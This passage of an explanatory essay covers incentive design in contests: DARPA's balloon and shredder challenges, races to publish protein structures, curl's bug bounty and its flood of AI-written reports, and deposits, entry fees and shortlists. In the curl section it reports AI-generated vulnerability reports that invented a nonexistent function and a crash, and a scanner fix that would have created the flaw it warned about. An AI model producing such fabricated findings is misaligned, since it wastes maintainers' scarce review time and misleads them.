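Recruiters can still be tempted to add a false name, since appearing twice in the chain earns them $800 instead of $400. The limit on chain length discourages this because every false name uses up a place. If everyone invites three people and a chain can have at most five names, the person at the top has 120 people below them. With one false name they have only 39, so they earn double the fee about a third as often.

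That argument holds only if the recruiter faces enough competition from outside their own branch. Otherwise, the recruiter may prefer to have fewer people below them and a better chance of finding the balloon personally. The scheme must therefore start with a minimum number of people. When b is P/H, as here, 2H + 13 starters are enough and the total payment is 2P. When b equals P, 15 starters are enough but the total payment is (H + 1) × P. Babaioff and colleagues combine the two versions, using generous fees in a few short branches and small fees in the rest. The combined scheme needs 15 starters and costs at most 3P on average, however large the network.

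Making MIT's scheme safe against false names would have removed most of the reward for inviting someone likely to find a balloon. With a limit of 14 levels and the same $4,000 per balloon, every recruiter would have earned $143, including the finder's direct recruiter, who got $1,000 under the actual rule. The safe scheme would have needed 41 starters, far fewer than the 845 trees MIT had.

The protection against false names is also weaker in practice than in the model, which assumes that everyone has at least three people to invite. MIT's recruits brought in fewer than one person each on average. Someone whose branch is unlikely to come near the limit loses almost nobody by adding a false name, so people would probably be tempted to add them again.

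Babaioff and colleagues prove that when recruitment chains can reach three levels, no scheme that keeps people from gaining by using false names can also make honest recruiting the best choice regardless of what others do. Their own scheme relies on participants ruling out bad strategies, expecting others to do the same, and repeating this reasoning until only honest recruiting is left.

### False sightings

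MIT's rule gave people a reason to report balloons but no reason to be careful, because there was no penalty for a wrong report. *Crowdsourcing contest dilemma* (Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues, 2014) reports that most of the submissions the team received were false. Some included fabricated photographs of people posing as DARPA officials. DARPA describes a decoy balloon in Michigan with an impostor official beside it, and a team called the Nerdfighters that ran a misinformation campaign against its rivals.

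Teams checked reported sightings by comparing the location of the sender's IP address with the reported location, examining photographs, telephoning people nearby or sending a trusted member to look. Sending someone usually produced an answer within two hours, which was fast enough for a nine-hour contest, but only teams with people in the right places could do it.

Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues (2012), in *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing*, point out that earlier work on referral payments assumed that all reports were correct. Two teams in the Network Challenge offered to pay for confirmations as well as sightings, but it is hard to decide what to pay checkers for. A checker who is paid only when a sighting proves genuine earns nothing for exposing a fake, even though exposing fakes is most of the work. A flat fee tempts the checker to answer without looking. A team can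 deal with this by sending some checkers to places where it already knows the answer, or by using people it trusts, as the successful teams did.

### The shredded documents

In 2011 DARPA posted images of five handwritten documents that it had shredded into more than 10,000 pieces. Its Shredder Challenge offered $50,000 to the first team to reconstruct them all and answer questions about their contents. The puzzles were worth 50 points in all, the top team received $1,000 per point, and the contest had a closing date in case nobody finished (DARPA, 2013).

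Manuel Cebrian, who had been on MIT's balloon team, led an entry from the University of California, San Diego. His team put the pieces on an online board where any volunteer could move them. According to Federal News Network, the team promised that if it won, it would use the prize to pay a dollar for each correctly placed piece, 50 cents to whoever had recruited the person who placed it, and 25 cents to whoever had recruited that recruiter. More than 3,600 people joined. The team started two weeks late and was among the top three of about 9,000 within five days.

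Then someone began wrecking the board at night. In the first attack, one person scattered and piled up the pieces in 416 moves, undoing the work of 342 people who had made 39,299 moves over 38 hours. The team could restore the board from its record of every move, but volunteers lost confidence, activity fell sharply, and no new people joined. A reputation system that the team introduced also slowed down newcomers. The team limited the last puzzle to its best performers and finished sixth.

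UC San Diego reported an anonymous email from someone who described the attacks accurately, claimed to be working on the puzzles too, and called crowdsourcing "basically cheating". The winning team, which used software to suggest matches and people to check them, denied any involvement. Cebrian said his team would have solved everything within a week without the sabotage. That is possible, but a crowd that was quick with small puzzles might still have struggled with the fifth, which had about 6,000 pieces. Cebrian acknowledged that the rules did not forbid interfering with other teams.

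### When rivals can attack

In *Crowdsourcing contest dilemma*, Naroditskiy and colleagues model two teams competing for a prize of 1. Each team first chooses to work in-house, which gives a result of 0, or to use an open crowd, which gives a result equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Both teams then see the results, and each can pay q to attack the other's crowd, which lowers the other team's result by d. The team with the better final result wins.

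Suppose both teams use crowds and the leader is ahead by less than d. The team behind can win by attacking, unless the leader attacks as well and so keeps its lead. If the leader attacks, it is sure to win and keeps 1 − q. If it doesn't, it wins only when the other team holds back. The leader is therefore indifferent between attacking and holding back when the team behind attacks with probability q. The team behind gets nothing if it holds back. If it attacks, its expected gain is the chance that the leader doesn't attack, minus q. This gain is zero, making the team behind indifferent too, when the leader attacks with probability 1 − q. As in the all-pay auction, the only equilibrium is for both sides to randomise.

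| Cost of an attack, for a prize of $50,000 | Leader attacks | Team behind attacks | Team behind wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| $25,000 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| $45,000 | 10% | 90% | 81% |

Making attacks more expensive makes things worse unless the cost is high enough to stop them. The leader attacks only to protect itself, so a higher cost discourages it from attacking and gives the team behind a better chance. The expected number of attacks stays at one, so the teams also waste more money as the cost rises. In a version where an attack succeeds only with probability s, nobody attacks once the cost exceeds s times the prize. A sponsor who wants to deter sabotage should therefore choose a severe penalty, such as disqualification, over a mild one.

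No experiment has tested this result, and it doesn't describe the Shredder Challenge very well because it depends on both teams having crowds that the other can attack. San Diego's rivals worked in private, so San Diego could not have retaliated. In the model, a closed team attacks an open one whenever the attack would give it the lead and cost less than the prize is worth.

The amount of damage an attack can do, d, matters more. If d is below 1/2, both teams use crowds in equilibrium, whatever an attack costs. If d is above 1/2, both teams working in-house is also an equilibrium, and it is the only one when attacks are cheap enough (for d = 0.6, when an attack costs less than 56 per cent of the prize). The sponsor then loses the benefit of the crowds. The teams' payoffs don't include this loss, because they depend only on who wins and not on how good the winning result is.

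The balloon hunt was less vulnerable to this because a false sighting wasted a team's time but left its true sightings intact. On the puzzle board, one person could quickly destroy what hundreds had built. Teams can limit the damage by keeping backups or by letting newcomers move only a few pieces until they have proved reliable. *Rating Protocol Design for Extortion and Cooperation in the Crowdsourcing Contest Dilemma* (2017) proposes that the requester rate workers, rewarding those who do the task without attacking others and punishing the rest.

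Sponsors can also avoid showing attackers which team to target. DARPA published the standings during the Shredder Challenge, and the attacks on the San Diego team began on 20 November, the day its new position appeared on the leaderboard. A public ranking doesn't carry this risk on Kaggle, where nobody can alter a rival's entry.

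## Protein structures: the race to publish first

Scientific races often have no sponsor to set the target and prize in advance, as DARPA did for its balloon hunt. When several laboratories work on the same problem, the first to publish gets credit as the discoverer, which leads to citations, grants and jobs. Individual journal editors and readers, rather than a sponsor, decide how much credit the runner-up gets. Scientists call losing such a race getting scooped.

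These races are hard to study. Two papers on the same question usually differ in method, and a team that loses may drop its project without leaving a record. Structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, avoids most of these problems. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. Most teams find the shape by growing crystals of the protein, firing X-rays at them and building a model that fits the resulting pattern. Two teams that do this for the same protein are looking for the same answer.

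Journals require teams to upload their structures to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publishing. The archive records the upload date but keeps the structure hidden until the paper comes out, or for a year if no paper appears. Anyone can later see which teams were working on the same protein at the same time and who finished first, even if the loser never published. The archive also checks every structure with the same software, which gives a measure of quality that does not depend on the authors' fame.

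### The tenth team saves three days

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, models a race in which each firm pays for research at the start and succeeds at a random time, and the first to succeed takes the whole reward. A firm's chance of success per month stays constant, so one that has worked for a year without success is no closer than one that began yesterday.

Suppose each team succeeds at a rate of h per month, so it would need 1/h months on average if it worked alone. When n teams work independently, their rates add, and the first success takes 1/(nh) months on average. Each team is equally likely to be first, so its expected reward is 1/n of the total. If the teams' rates differ, each team's chance of winning is its share of the total rate, as in a lottery contest. In the table, each team would need ten months on average if it worked alone.

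| Teams | Average wait for the first success | Time saved by the last team to join | Each team's expected share of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 months | – | 100% |
| 2 | 5 months | 5 months | 50% |
| 3 | 3.3 months | 1.7 months | 33% |
| 5 | 2 months | 15 days | 20% |
| 10 | 1 month | 3 days | 10% |

A tenth team that joins the race can expect a tenth of the reward. That share comes entirely from the other nine teams, whose chances of winning each fall from a ninth to a tenth. The tenth team's entry also gives everyone else the result three days sooner.

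This is why too many teams may enter. Suppose the reward is worth 100, taking part costs each team 10, and each month of waiting costs the public 10. Teams keep joining until the expected reward just covers the cost, so ten take part. But three teams would be best, because a fourth costs 10 and shortens the wait by less than a month, which is worth only 8.3. With ten teams, the waiting and the research together cost 110, the same as with one team working alone for ten months. In Loury's model, firms that can choose how much to spend also spend too much, because each ignores the harm to its rivals' chances.

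Too few teams enter when the public gains far more from a discovery than the winner does. If each month of waiting cost the public 1,000, 32 teams would be worth having, but still only ten would enter. *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, by Sah and Stiglitz, describes a market that does less research than society would want, and a review by Gilbert notes evidence that research has a higher return for society than for the firms that pay for it. This shortfall is probably common in basic science, because anybody can build on a published result for free. Extra teams are also more useful than the model implies if they try different methods, some of which might never work, or if a second result makes people more confident in the first.

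### What the second team loses

How many teams join a race, and how much they hurry, also depends on what the runner-up gets. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the runner-up's rewards using the Protein Data Bank. They looked for cases in which two teams had uploaded structures of the same or a very similar protein before either structure became public. The team whose structure came out first was the winner. Both teams had finished independently, so the loser would have been first if the winner had not existed. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects.

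In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein on 27 March 2013. A team in Leiden, which had collected its X-ray data seven months before Irvine did, uploaded a nearly identical structure a week later. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

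| Outcome | Winning projects | Difference for the losing project |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 88% | 2.6 points lower |
| In one of the ten leading journals | 32% | 6 points lower |
| Citations in five years | 29 | 21% fewer |
| Among the most-cited tenth of papers | 15% | 3.6 points lower |

The losing paper gets about 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations, whereas Loury assumed that losers get nothing. Winners came from highly ranked universities slightly more often than losers did, but adjusting for this barely changed the estimates.

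The second paper loses citations mostly because it tends to appear in a less prestigious journal. Among races in which both papers appeared in ranked journals, the second received 16 per cent fewer citations, but only 4 per cent fewer after adjusting for the journal. Of the losing papers that appeared in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, 90 per cent were already under review when the rival's structure came out. Editors at such journals probably reject most papers submitted after a rival has published the result, although Hill and Stein had no data on rejections.

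Reputation also affects the split of citations. A well-regarded team received 65 per cent when it beat a little-known one, but a little-known team that beat a well-regarded one received only 46 per cent, less than its rival.

Losing a race has only a modest effect on the paper, but it may matter more for careers, especially those of young scientists. Over the next five years, members of losing teams received 20 per cent fewer citations to their other work. Scientists who had been publishing for seven years or less received 34 per cent fewer, and were 12 per cent less likely to publish anything else in the life sciences. The estimates for ten years are smaller and too imprecise to show whether the loss lasts.

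Teams that lost earlier, after collecting their X-ray data but before uploading a structure, could still change their plans. Those that carried on took 1.4 years longer to publish than teams that lost after uploading. They added more structures to the paper, wrote more about what the protein does, and often used the winner's structure as a starting point. They still received 28 per cent fewer citations than the winners, and this figure leaves out the teams that gave up.

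### What scientists expect to lose

Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and 822 replied. The last column of the table covers the races most like the imagined one, those in which a team lost early and at least one paper appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

| | Scientists' estimate | All the data | Most similar races |
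|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after losing | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost compared with the winner | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Only 9 per cent of the scientists Hill and Stein contacted replied, and those who worry about rivals may have been more likely to do so. Some may also have been thinking of rivals who publish something closely related without solving the same structure, which the data do not include. But the gaps between the survey answers and the data are large, and scientists base their decisions on the loss they expect.

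### Careful or quick

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) model how long a team chooses to work on a project it has started. More time improves the result but increases the risk that a rival will publish first, and the team does not know when its rival started.

Suppose careful work takes twelve months and produces a structure worth 100, while hurried work takes six months and produces one worth 85. A rival is working on the same protein and may have started at any time up to a year earlier or later. If both teams take the same time, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one hurries, it finishes first three times in four. Each team earns the value of its structure multiplied by its share of the credit.

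| Credit for first and second | Both careful | Team hurries, rival is careful | Team is careful, rival hurries | Both hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 | 50 | 64 | 25 | 42.5 |
| 71 : 29 (what biologists expect) | 50 | 51 | 39.5 | 42.5 |
| 56 : 44 (what the data show) | 50 | 45 | 47 | 42.5 |

If the first team to publish gets all the credit, or if the credit is split the way biologists expect, each team does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. Both then end up worse off than if both had been careful. With the split found in the data, each team does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. In this example, scientists hurry only because they overestimate how much credit they would lose by coming second.

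Hill and Stein predict that scientists will do their hastiest work on the most important proteins, because these attract rivals. In the example, when the winner takes all the credit, a team should be careful if it thinks the chance of having a rival is below 46 per cent, and hurry if it thinks the chance is above 52 per cent. The protein's importance does not affect this choice directly, because it raises the value of careful and hurried work in the same proportion.

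### Important proteins, worse structures

To test this, they needed to estimate how promising each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They did this by predicting a paper's citations from facts available in advance, such as the organism the protein comes from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th, using about 16,000 first structures from university and company laboratories.

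About 10 per cent of the promising proteins were involved in a race, compared with 6 per cent of the others. Teams finished the promising proteins' structures two and a half months faster, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality score combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the model fits data the team had set aside for testing, and the share of physically implausible bond angles.

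Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only about a tenth, so most of it probably doesn't arise because promising proteins are harder to solve. The gap was still about half a standard deviation between projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing promising proteins can't explain most of it.

The best check on whether racing lowers quality comes from teams that don't depend on being first. From the early 2000s, governments and other funders paid "structural genomics" groups to work out the structures of a wide range of proteins so that others could use the results. These groups published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories. On unpromising proteins, the two kinds of team produced work of about the same quality. On promising ones, the structural genomics groups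 took slightly longer than on other proteins, while the other laboratories took less time and did clearly worse work.

The structural genomics groups also produced somewhat lower-quality structures for more promising proteins, perhaps because those proteins are harder or because these groups care a little about being first. Hill and Stein subtract this decline from the one in ordinary laboratories and attribute the rest to competition. By this estimate, competition makes ordinary laboratories finish promising proteins four months sooner and lowers quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The estimate assumes that promise and difficulty are related in the same way for both kinds of team, which is uncertain because the structural genomics groups mostly solved smaller and less-studied proteins.

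A survey experiment supports the same explanation. Hill and Stein told some of 309 structural biologists to imagine that another team was almost certainly working on the same project, and told the rest that this was unlikely. The group with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months instead of 17, and scored 3.4 per cent lower on planned checks, such as repeating key experiments. The drop in checks may be small partly because researchers were reluctant to admit that they would skip them. Among more than 8,000 researchers in other fields, from ecology to optics, the prospect of a rival also shortened the planned time, and it reduced planned checks in nearly every field.

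### What hurrying costs

A rough structure is often enough to understand what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit the protein requires more detail. By one rule of thumb, the resolution must be 2.5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) or better. About 35 per cent of the ordinary laboratories' structures fall short of this.

Scientists can solve a protein's structure again, and later versions recover most of the lost quality. But a better version usually needs new crystals and X-ray data, so the second team pays most of the cost again. The first improvement takes 3.1 years on average. Assuming $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that repeat work since 1971 has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion.

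That range probably overstates what racing cost. The upper figure counts every repeated structure, though well under half of them improved on the original. The lower figure still assumes that nobody would have solved those proteins again if the first team had taken its time. But neither figure includes the cost of delaying drug research that needed a usable structure. Getting the first version four months sooner and then waiting three years for a better one is good for somebody who needs only the rough shape, but bad for a drug designer.

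### Sharing the credit

If the runner-up received more credit, teams would have less reason to hurry. Their first structures would be better but would come later, and that delay could be harmful when the protein belongs to a new virus.

The effect of sharing credit on the number of teams is less obvious. If two equal teams divide a fixed amount of credit, each expects half of it whatever the split, so sharing doesn't attract more teams. But if the second paper's credit comes on top of the first's, entering becomes more attractive. A winner with 100 citations and a loser with 79 would average 89.5 each, compared with 50 if the winner took all of 100. Hill and Stein's data don't show which case is closer to the truth, because they compare winners with losers, not with what winners would have received without a rival. More entrants would mean more duplicated work, some of it useful as confirmation.

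Sharing the reward should also reduce secrecy, since a team that is less afraid of losing has less reason to hide its progress. Four in five of the biologists in the survey said they rarely or never circulate findings before a journal publishes them. Crystallographers have a particular reason for secrecy, because their work is expensive and a rival can easily copy the result. In this field, a team that uploaded its structure before the rival's became public cannot have copied it. The upload date therefore answers the usual objection to rewarding a second team, which is that nobody can tell whether it copied the first.

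Structural biologists once had a custom that prevented hurried work. When a team grew crystals of a protein, it would announce this, and other teams left that protein alone. Growing crystals depends heavily on luck, so success is more likely when several teams try. Once a team has good crystals, building the model is mostly steady work, and a second team adds little. The custom let teams compete while competition was useful, then gave the winner time to be careful. It broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

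Journals have tried to narrow the gap in rewards between publishing first and second. In 2017 *eLife* said it would not penalise a paper because a similar one had come out a few weeks or months earlier. In 2018 *PLOS Biology* formally agreed to consider papers that confirm or extend a recently published study. Lab Manager's *How to foster innovation in science* describes a model by Leonid Tiokhin of Eindhoven University of Technology and his colleagues in which such protection gives researchers more time to collect data, though Tiokhin calls it "no panacea".

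About three quarters of the citation loss depends on which journal accepts the paper, so journals could in principle remove most of it. But the most prestigious ones would have to take part, and *Science* asks its reviewers to judge whether a paper's conclusions are new. One publisher would share data on its review times with Hill and Stein only anonymously, because it did not want public evidence that it publishes scooped papers. A policy of accepting scooped papers at a few journals probably does little to reassure a scientist who hopes to publish in *Science*.

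### Racing after AlphaFold

In late 2020 the AI company DeepMind announced that its program AlphaFold could predict the shapes of many proteins from their sequences alone. Within a week Clancy, who writes the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, remarked that AlphaFold had disrupted the field. DeepMind has since released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, which anyone can look up for free. Being the first to determine the shape of an ordinary single protein by experiment must therefore be worth much less than before. Teams still have reason to race for results that need experimental evidence, such as exactly how a drug binds to its target.

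Structure prediction has probably changed these races too. Crystallographers can now start their model from a predicted shape, as losing teams used to do with the winner's structure, so modelling takes less time. They still have to grow the crystals, so the outcome depends more on luck, as in Loury's model, and less on whether a team models carefully or hurriedly. Hill and Stein's data end in 2018 and cannot show whether teams now hurry less.

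## The curl bug bounty: when entries cost almost nothing to make

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay the first person to report each security flaw in a piece of software. Duplicate and invalid reports earn nothing. This makes it a race to be first, like the race to publish a protein's structure, but the sponsor has to check every report. Sponsors could manage this when even a plausible report took skill and time to produce, but AI tools have since removed most of that work.

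curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, usually as a hidden part of other software, and it has more than twenty billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has recorded the history of its bounty on his blog and in emails. The first scheme folded soon after it began, because the company running it could not get firms to fund it, as Stenberg (2018), in *to bounty or not to bounty*, explained. A new one opened on the reporting platform HackerOne in April 2019, and Stenberg (2019), in *the curl hackerone bug bounty*, offered up to $2,000 per report.

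The curl bug bounty lasted almost seven years. Stenberg's post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) counts 87 confirmed flaws and over $100,000 in rewards, or about $1,150 per flaw. An outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, covered the cost. In the earlier years more than 15 per cent of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 per cent. Some reports were made up. Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examine one that named a nonexistent function and described a crash that never happened.

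In September 2025 curl's security team had seven members and was receiving three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Assessing one could take hours to several days and usually involved several people. The team couldn't simply skip the bad reports, because good ones arrived alongside them. In his weekly email of 19 September 2025, Stenberg described getting some of the worst AI-written reports in the same week as several very accurate reports, most of which came from one researcher, Joshua Rogers.

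### When a doubtful report is worth sending

Suppose a valid report earns $1,000 and making one costs the reporter c. Someone who thinks their report has a probability p of being valid gains 1,000p − c on average, so it is worth sending if

p > c/1,000.

If a valid report earns $1,000 and each report takes $100 worth of work, people send only those with a better than 10 per cent chance of being valid. If an AI tool writes a report for $1, it is worth sending if its chance of being valid is above 0.1 per cent.

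Now suppose the sponsor spends $100 reviewing each report. To find one valid report among the weakest that people still send, it has to review ten on average in the first case, at a cost of $1,000, and a thousand in the second, at a cost of $100,000. In general, this costs r × B/c, where r is the cost of a review, B is the bounty and c is the cost of writing a report. A larger bounty therefore makes the weakest reports less likely to be valid, just as cheaper writing does.

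If each review cost $100, curl's figures imply that identifying a real flaw cost less than $670 in the earlier years and more than $2,000 in 2025. The true costs were probably much higher, since a review that takes several people hours costs more than $100.

Duplicates add to the load. If ten people run the same tool and find the same flaw, the sponsor gets ten reports, and each person has a one in ten chance of being first. Paying only for the first report also encourages people to submit findings unchecked, because taking time to check makes it more likely that somebody else reports the flaw first.

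### Taking the money away

In *A future off HackerOne?* (August 2025), Stenberg planned to leave HackerOne, then drop the rewards if that did not help, and then perhaps ask reporters for a contract or a deposit. He suspected that dropping the rewards would not change much. The project instead left HackerOne and dropped the rewards together, ending the bounty on 31 January 2026 and moving reports to GitHub, which hosts curl's code. The maintainers concluded in new documentation, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems.

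The number of reports then fell substantially, but Stenberg could not tell how much of the fall was due to ending the rewards and how much to changing sites (*curl security moves again*, 2026). GitHub lacked features the team needed, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. By late April reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of real vulnerabilities back at 15 to 16 per cent. Stenberg reported in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports have practically disappeared since the spring.

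Reports improved after the bounty ended, but AI tools were improving at the same time and almost every reporter was using them, so it is hard to tell how much ending the bounty helped. More reports arrived once there was no bounty, so money was clearly not the only reason people sent them. HackerOne's figures show that Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid bounties, saw no meaningful rise in reports over the year before curl's bounty ended. The arithmetic explains why a junk report was worth sending, but not why curl received so many more of them than similar projects, and Stenberg does not know why either.

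Reporters still get public credit for a confirmed flaw, and some companies scan free software as a service. By Stenberg's count in mid-November 2026, the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities since January, nearly as many as the bounty had produced since 2019. In May 2026 he estimated that AI code analysers had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, and that probably a dozen or more of those bugs were vulnerabilities.

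One of the flaws was curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023, which Luna Tong of the AI company Anthropic found with the company's scanner on 15 September 2026. According to Stenberg's blog, a malicious server could, under rare conditions, run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. The project released a fix on 14 October.

### When most reports are right

Most findings are much less serious. In November Anthropic's scanner sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and found that three were not bugs at all. The remaining report was so wrong that its suggested fix would have created the flaw it warned about. Earlier scans had similar results. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which the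 maintainers accepted one. In June the security firm Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, sent 22 issues, and Stenberg wrote in an email on 12 June that the team was treating one of them as a vulnerability.

The findings were mostly accurate, but they often involved combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. A project can't ignore them, because a few are real vulnerabilities and attackers can run the same tools. Stenberg adds in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that somebody else can register a true vulnerability in the international catalogue if curl refuses to.

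The maintainers have tried to ration their own time instead. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg called this possibly their best decision in a long while. He knew of no harm from the pause but said it was too early to be sure. In his email of 24 October, he described about ten new reports a day. From 26 October, the project asked people to post all but the most serious flaws in public so that more volunteers could help assess them. In his latest weekly email, on 5 December, he reported that Anthropic's scanner had produced 25 more findings, which the team had put off until after the next release.

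A bounty pays people to search, which made sense when searching was expensive and reports were few. Now searching is cheap, and too few people can judge the results. Stenberg's slides include an example from the firm Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

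### Deposits and entry fees

One way to discourage weak reports is to ask for a deposit, which reporters get back only if the report is valid. With a bounty of $1,000, a deposit of D and a cost of c, sending a report is worthwhile if

p > (c + D)/(1,000 + D).

| Cost of making a report | Deposit | Reports worth sending | Review cost of finding a valid one among the weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | None | Above 10% | $1,000 |
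| $1 | None | Above 0.1% | $100,000 |
| $1 | $50 | Above 4.9% | $2,060 |
| $1 | $110 | Above 10% | $1,000 |

A deposit of $110 discourages weak reports as well as $100 worth of work once did, and it wastes less. Reporters could not recover the work even if their report was valid, but they get the deposit back if it is, and the sponsor can spend forfeited deposits on reviewing. Someone with an even chance of being right would still expect to gain $444 from a report, compared with $499 without the deposit.

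A deposit's effect depends on p, the reporter's own estimate of the chance that the report will be confirmed. It would stop people who know their report is a long shot, but people whom an AI tool has convinced that a flaw is real would still submit, at least until they had lost a few deposits. A capable beginner who underrates their own work might stay away. A $50 deposit would also do little about the reports curl gets now, because their average chance of being confirmed is well above 5 per cent.

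Deposits also work badly without a reward. If the only benefit is public credit worth $50 to the reporter, a $50 deposit means that only reports with a better than 51 per cent chance of success are worth sending. Somebody who reports a flaw purely to be helpful would have to risk money and get nothing in return.

In a contest for the single best entry, even the losing entries may be competent. Ghosh and McAfee (2012), in *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, study equally able people who decide both whether to enter and how hard to work. They show that charging a small entry fee and giving the proceeds to the winner can improve the best entry, while paying people to enter can't improve the best entry but may raise the average quality.

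Suppose ten people can enter a contest for a prize of 100, and merely entering costs 1. In equilibrium, each enters with the same probability, and entrants gain nothing on average. Someone who enters but does no more than the minimum wins only if the other nine stay out. If each person stays out with probability s, that entrant's expected winnings are 100 × s⁹, which must equal the entry cost of 1. So s is about 60 per cent, and four people enter on average.

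With an entry fee of 10, a lone entrant pays 11 to take part, then wins the prize and gets the fee back. The condition becomes 110 × s⁹ = 11, so s rises to 77 per cent and only 2.3 people enter on average. Each competes for a bigger pot against fewer rivals, and the expected best entry rises from 52 to 56. The sponsor also has 44 per cent fewer entries to read, but the chance that nobody enters rises from under 1 per cent to about 8 per cent.

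Stenberg has so far refused to charge a fee. Taking small payments from all over the world would be complicated, and disputes and refunds would add work for the project. He also thinks a fee would put off some people who have found real flaws. He seems right about this for a project that pays nothing. Ghosh and McAfee's result does not contradict him, since their model assumes that everyone is equally able and can afford the fee.

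### Limits and reputations

A limit on submissions can discourage weak reports. Somebody who can have only two reports open at a time may lose the chance to send a better one by sending a weak one. curl now applies such a limit to proposed changes to its code, and Stenberg has said he would like a reporting system that can restrict how often people submit. But people can get around a limit by opening several accounts, and MIT's referral payments in the balloon hunt had the same weakness.

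Reputation deals with that better. Someone with a good record could lose it by sending rubbish, so the record works like a deposit built up over years, but someone with a new account has nothing to lose. curl banned and publicly ridiculed people who sent invented reports, but Stenberg found that HackerOne's reputation system and settings were not enough to keep them out. Requiring accounts to be older would stop some throwaway accounts, but it would also block honest people reporting their first flaw.

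With automatic checks, a sponsor doesn't have to judge the person submitting. A proposed change to curl's code has to pass about 200 automated jobs before a maintainer reviews it, and Stenberg believes this is why bad changes had been much less of a problem than bad reports. A sponsor could similarly reject any report that doesn't include a program demonstrating the flaw. AI tools now write such programs easily, so the requirement would add little work for honest reporters. It would catch invented crashes, but someone would still have to decide whether a real crash puts anyone at risk.

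### Letting only two people compete

Sponsors can also choose who competes. *When Everyone Can Submit*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that ran the Taskcn experiment, was prompted by crowding on contest sites. It finds that competition rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared, both in Kaggle's Playground Series, a run of practice contests, and in contests on the freelancing site Freelancer. The timing suggests that AI tools played a part, but a trend alone can't show how much.

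In their model, many people register, and each knows only their own ability. The sponsor ranks them by ability, admits the top few and announces the ability of the best person it turned away. Those on the shortlist then compete, knowing that every rival is at least that good. With linear costs, a single prize is best, as it is in an open contest. The shortlist that produces the best top entry has two people. When many people register, that entry is a third better than in an open contest. Total effort is the same whatever the size of the shortlist.

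When thousands register, the few best are almost equally able, so the people on the shortlist compete like equal rivals in an all-pay auction. The best entry averages 2/3 of the prize's value with two people on the shortlist, a third higher than the average of close to 1/2 in a large field, because admitting more people spreads the same total effort more thinly.

The gain is smaller with fewer registrants. In the table, the prize is 1 and abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the Taskcn model. The last column is for a sponsor who can't judge ability and picks two people at random.

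| People who register | Best entry, everyone competes | Best entry, the two ablest | Best entry, two at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

With ten registrants, an accurate shortlist makes the best entry 23 per cent better than in an open contest, while a random one makes it 44 per cent worse. If the sponsor's ranking is accurate in some contests and random in others, and the contestants can tell which, it would have to be accurate about two thirds of the time for shortlisting to match an open contest on average.

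Liu and colleagues assume that the sponsor can judge ability accurately from evidence such as past results, and report that their findings hold up in simulations where those judgements contain some error. The assumption is reasonable for Kaggle, where organisers can see the ratings of everyone who registers. It is less so when AI tools do much of the work, because a rating earned without AI may be a poor guide to how well someone uses it.

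The assumption fails for curl. Stenberg writes that most reports come from people who have never sent the project anything, often under a pseudonym, so there is no record to rank them by. A security project also wants to find every serious flaw rather than just receive the best report. Different people may find different flaws, so the project gains from a large field, as the sponsor of an unpredictable problem on Topcoder does.

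Shortlists may do harm over time even where they work well for a single contest. People who never get to compete can't build a track record, and a sponsor who always invites the two with the best ratings learns nothing about anyone else. Free software projects depend on finding new people. By late November 2026, curl had accepted code from more than 200 contributors that year, a record. Stenberg noted in an email on 21 November that many of them had help from AI tools. Only fourteen people had made ten or more accepted changes by then, and five of them were newcomers.

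## Australian medical research grants: the cost of writing proposals

curl's maintainers received too many reports because writing one had become almost free. Research funders have the opposite problem, because a grant proposal takes weeks to write and the funder has no use for it afterwards. A funder that receives thousands of proposals wants a few hundred research projects, and it reads the proposals only to choose among them.

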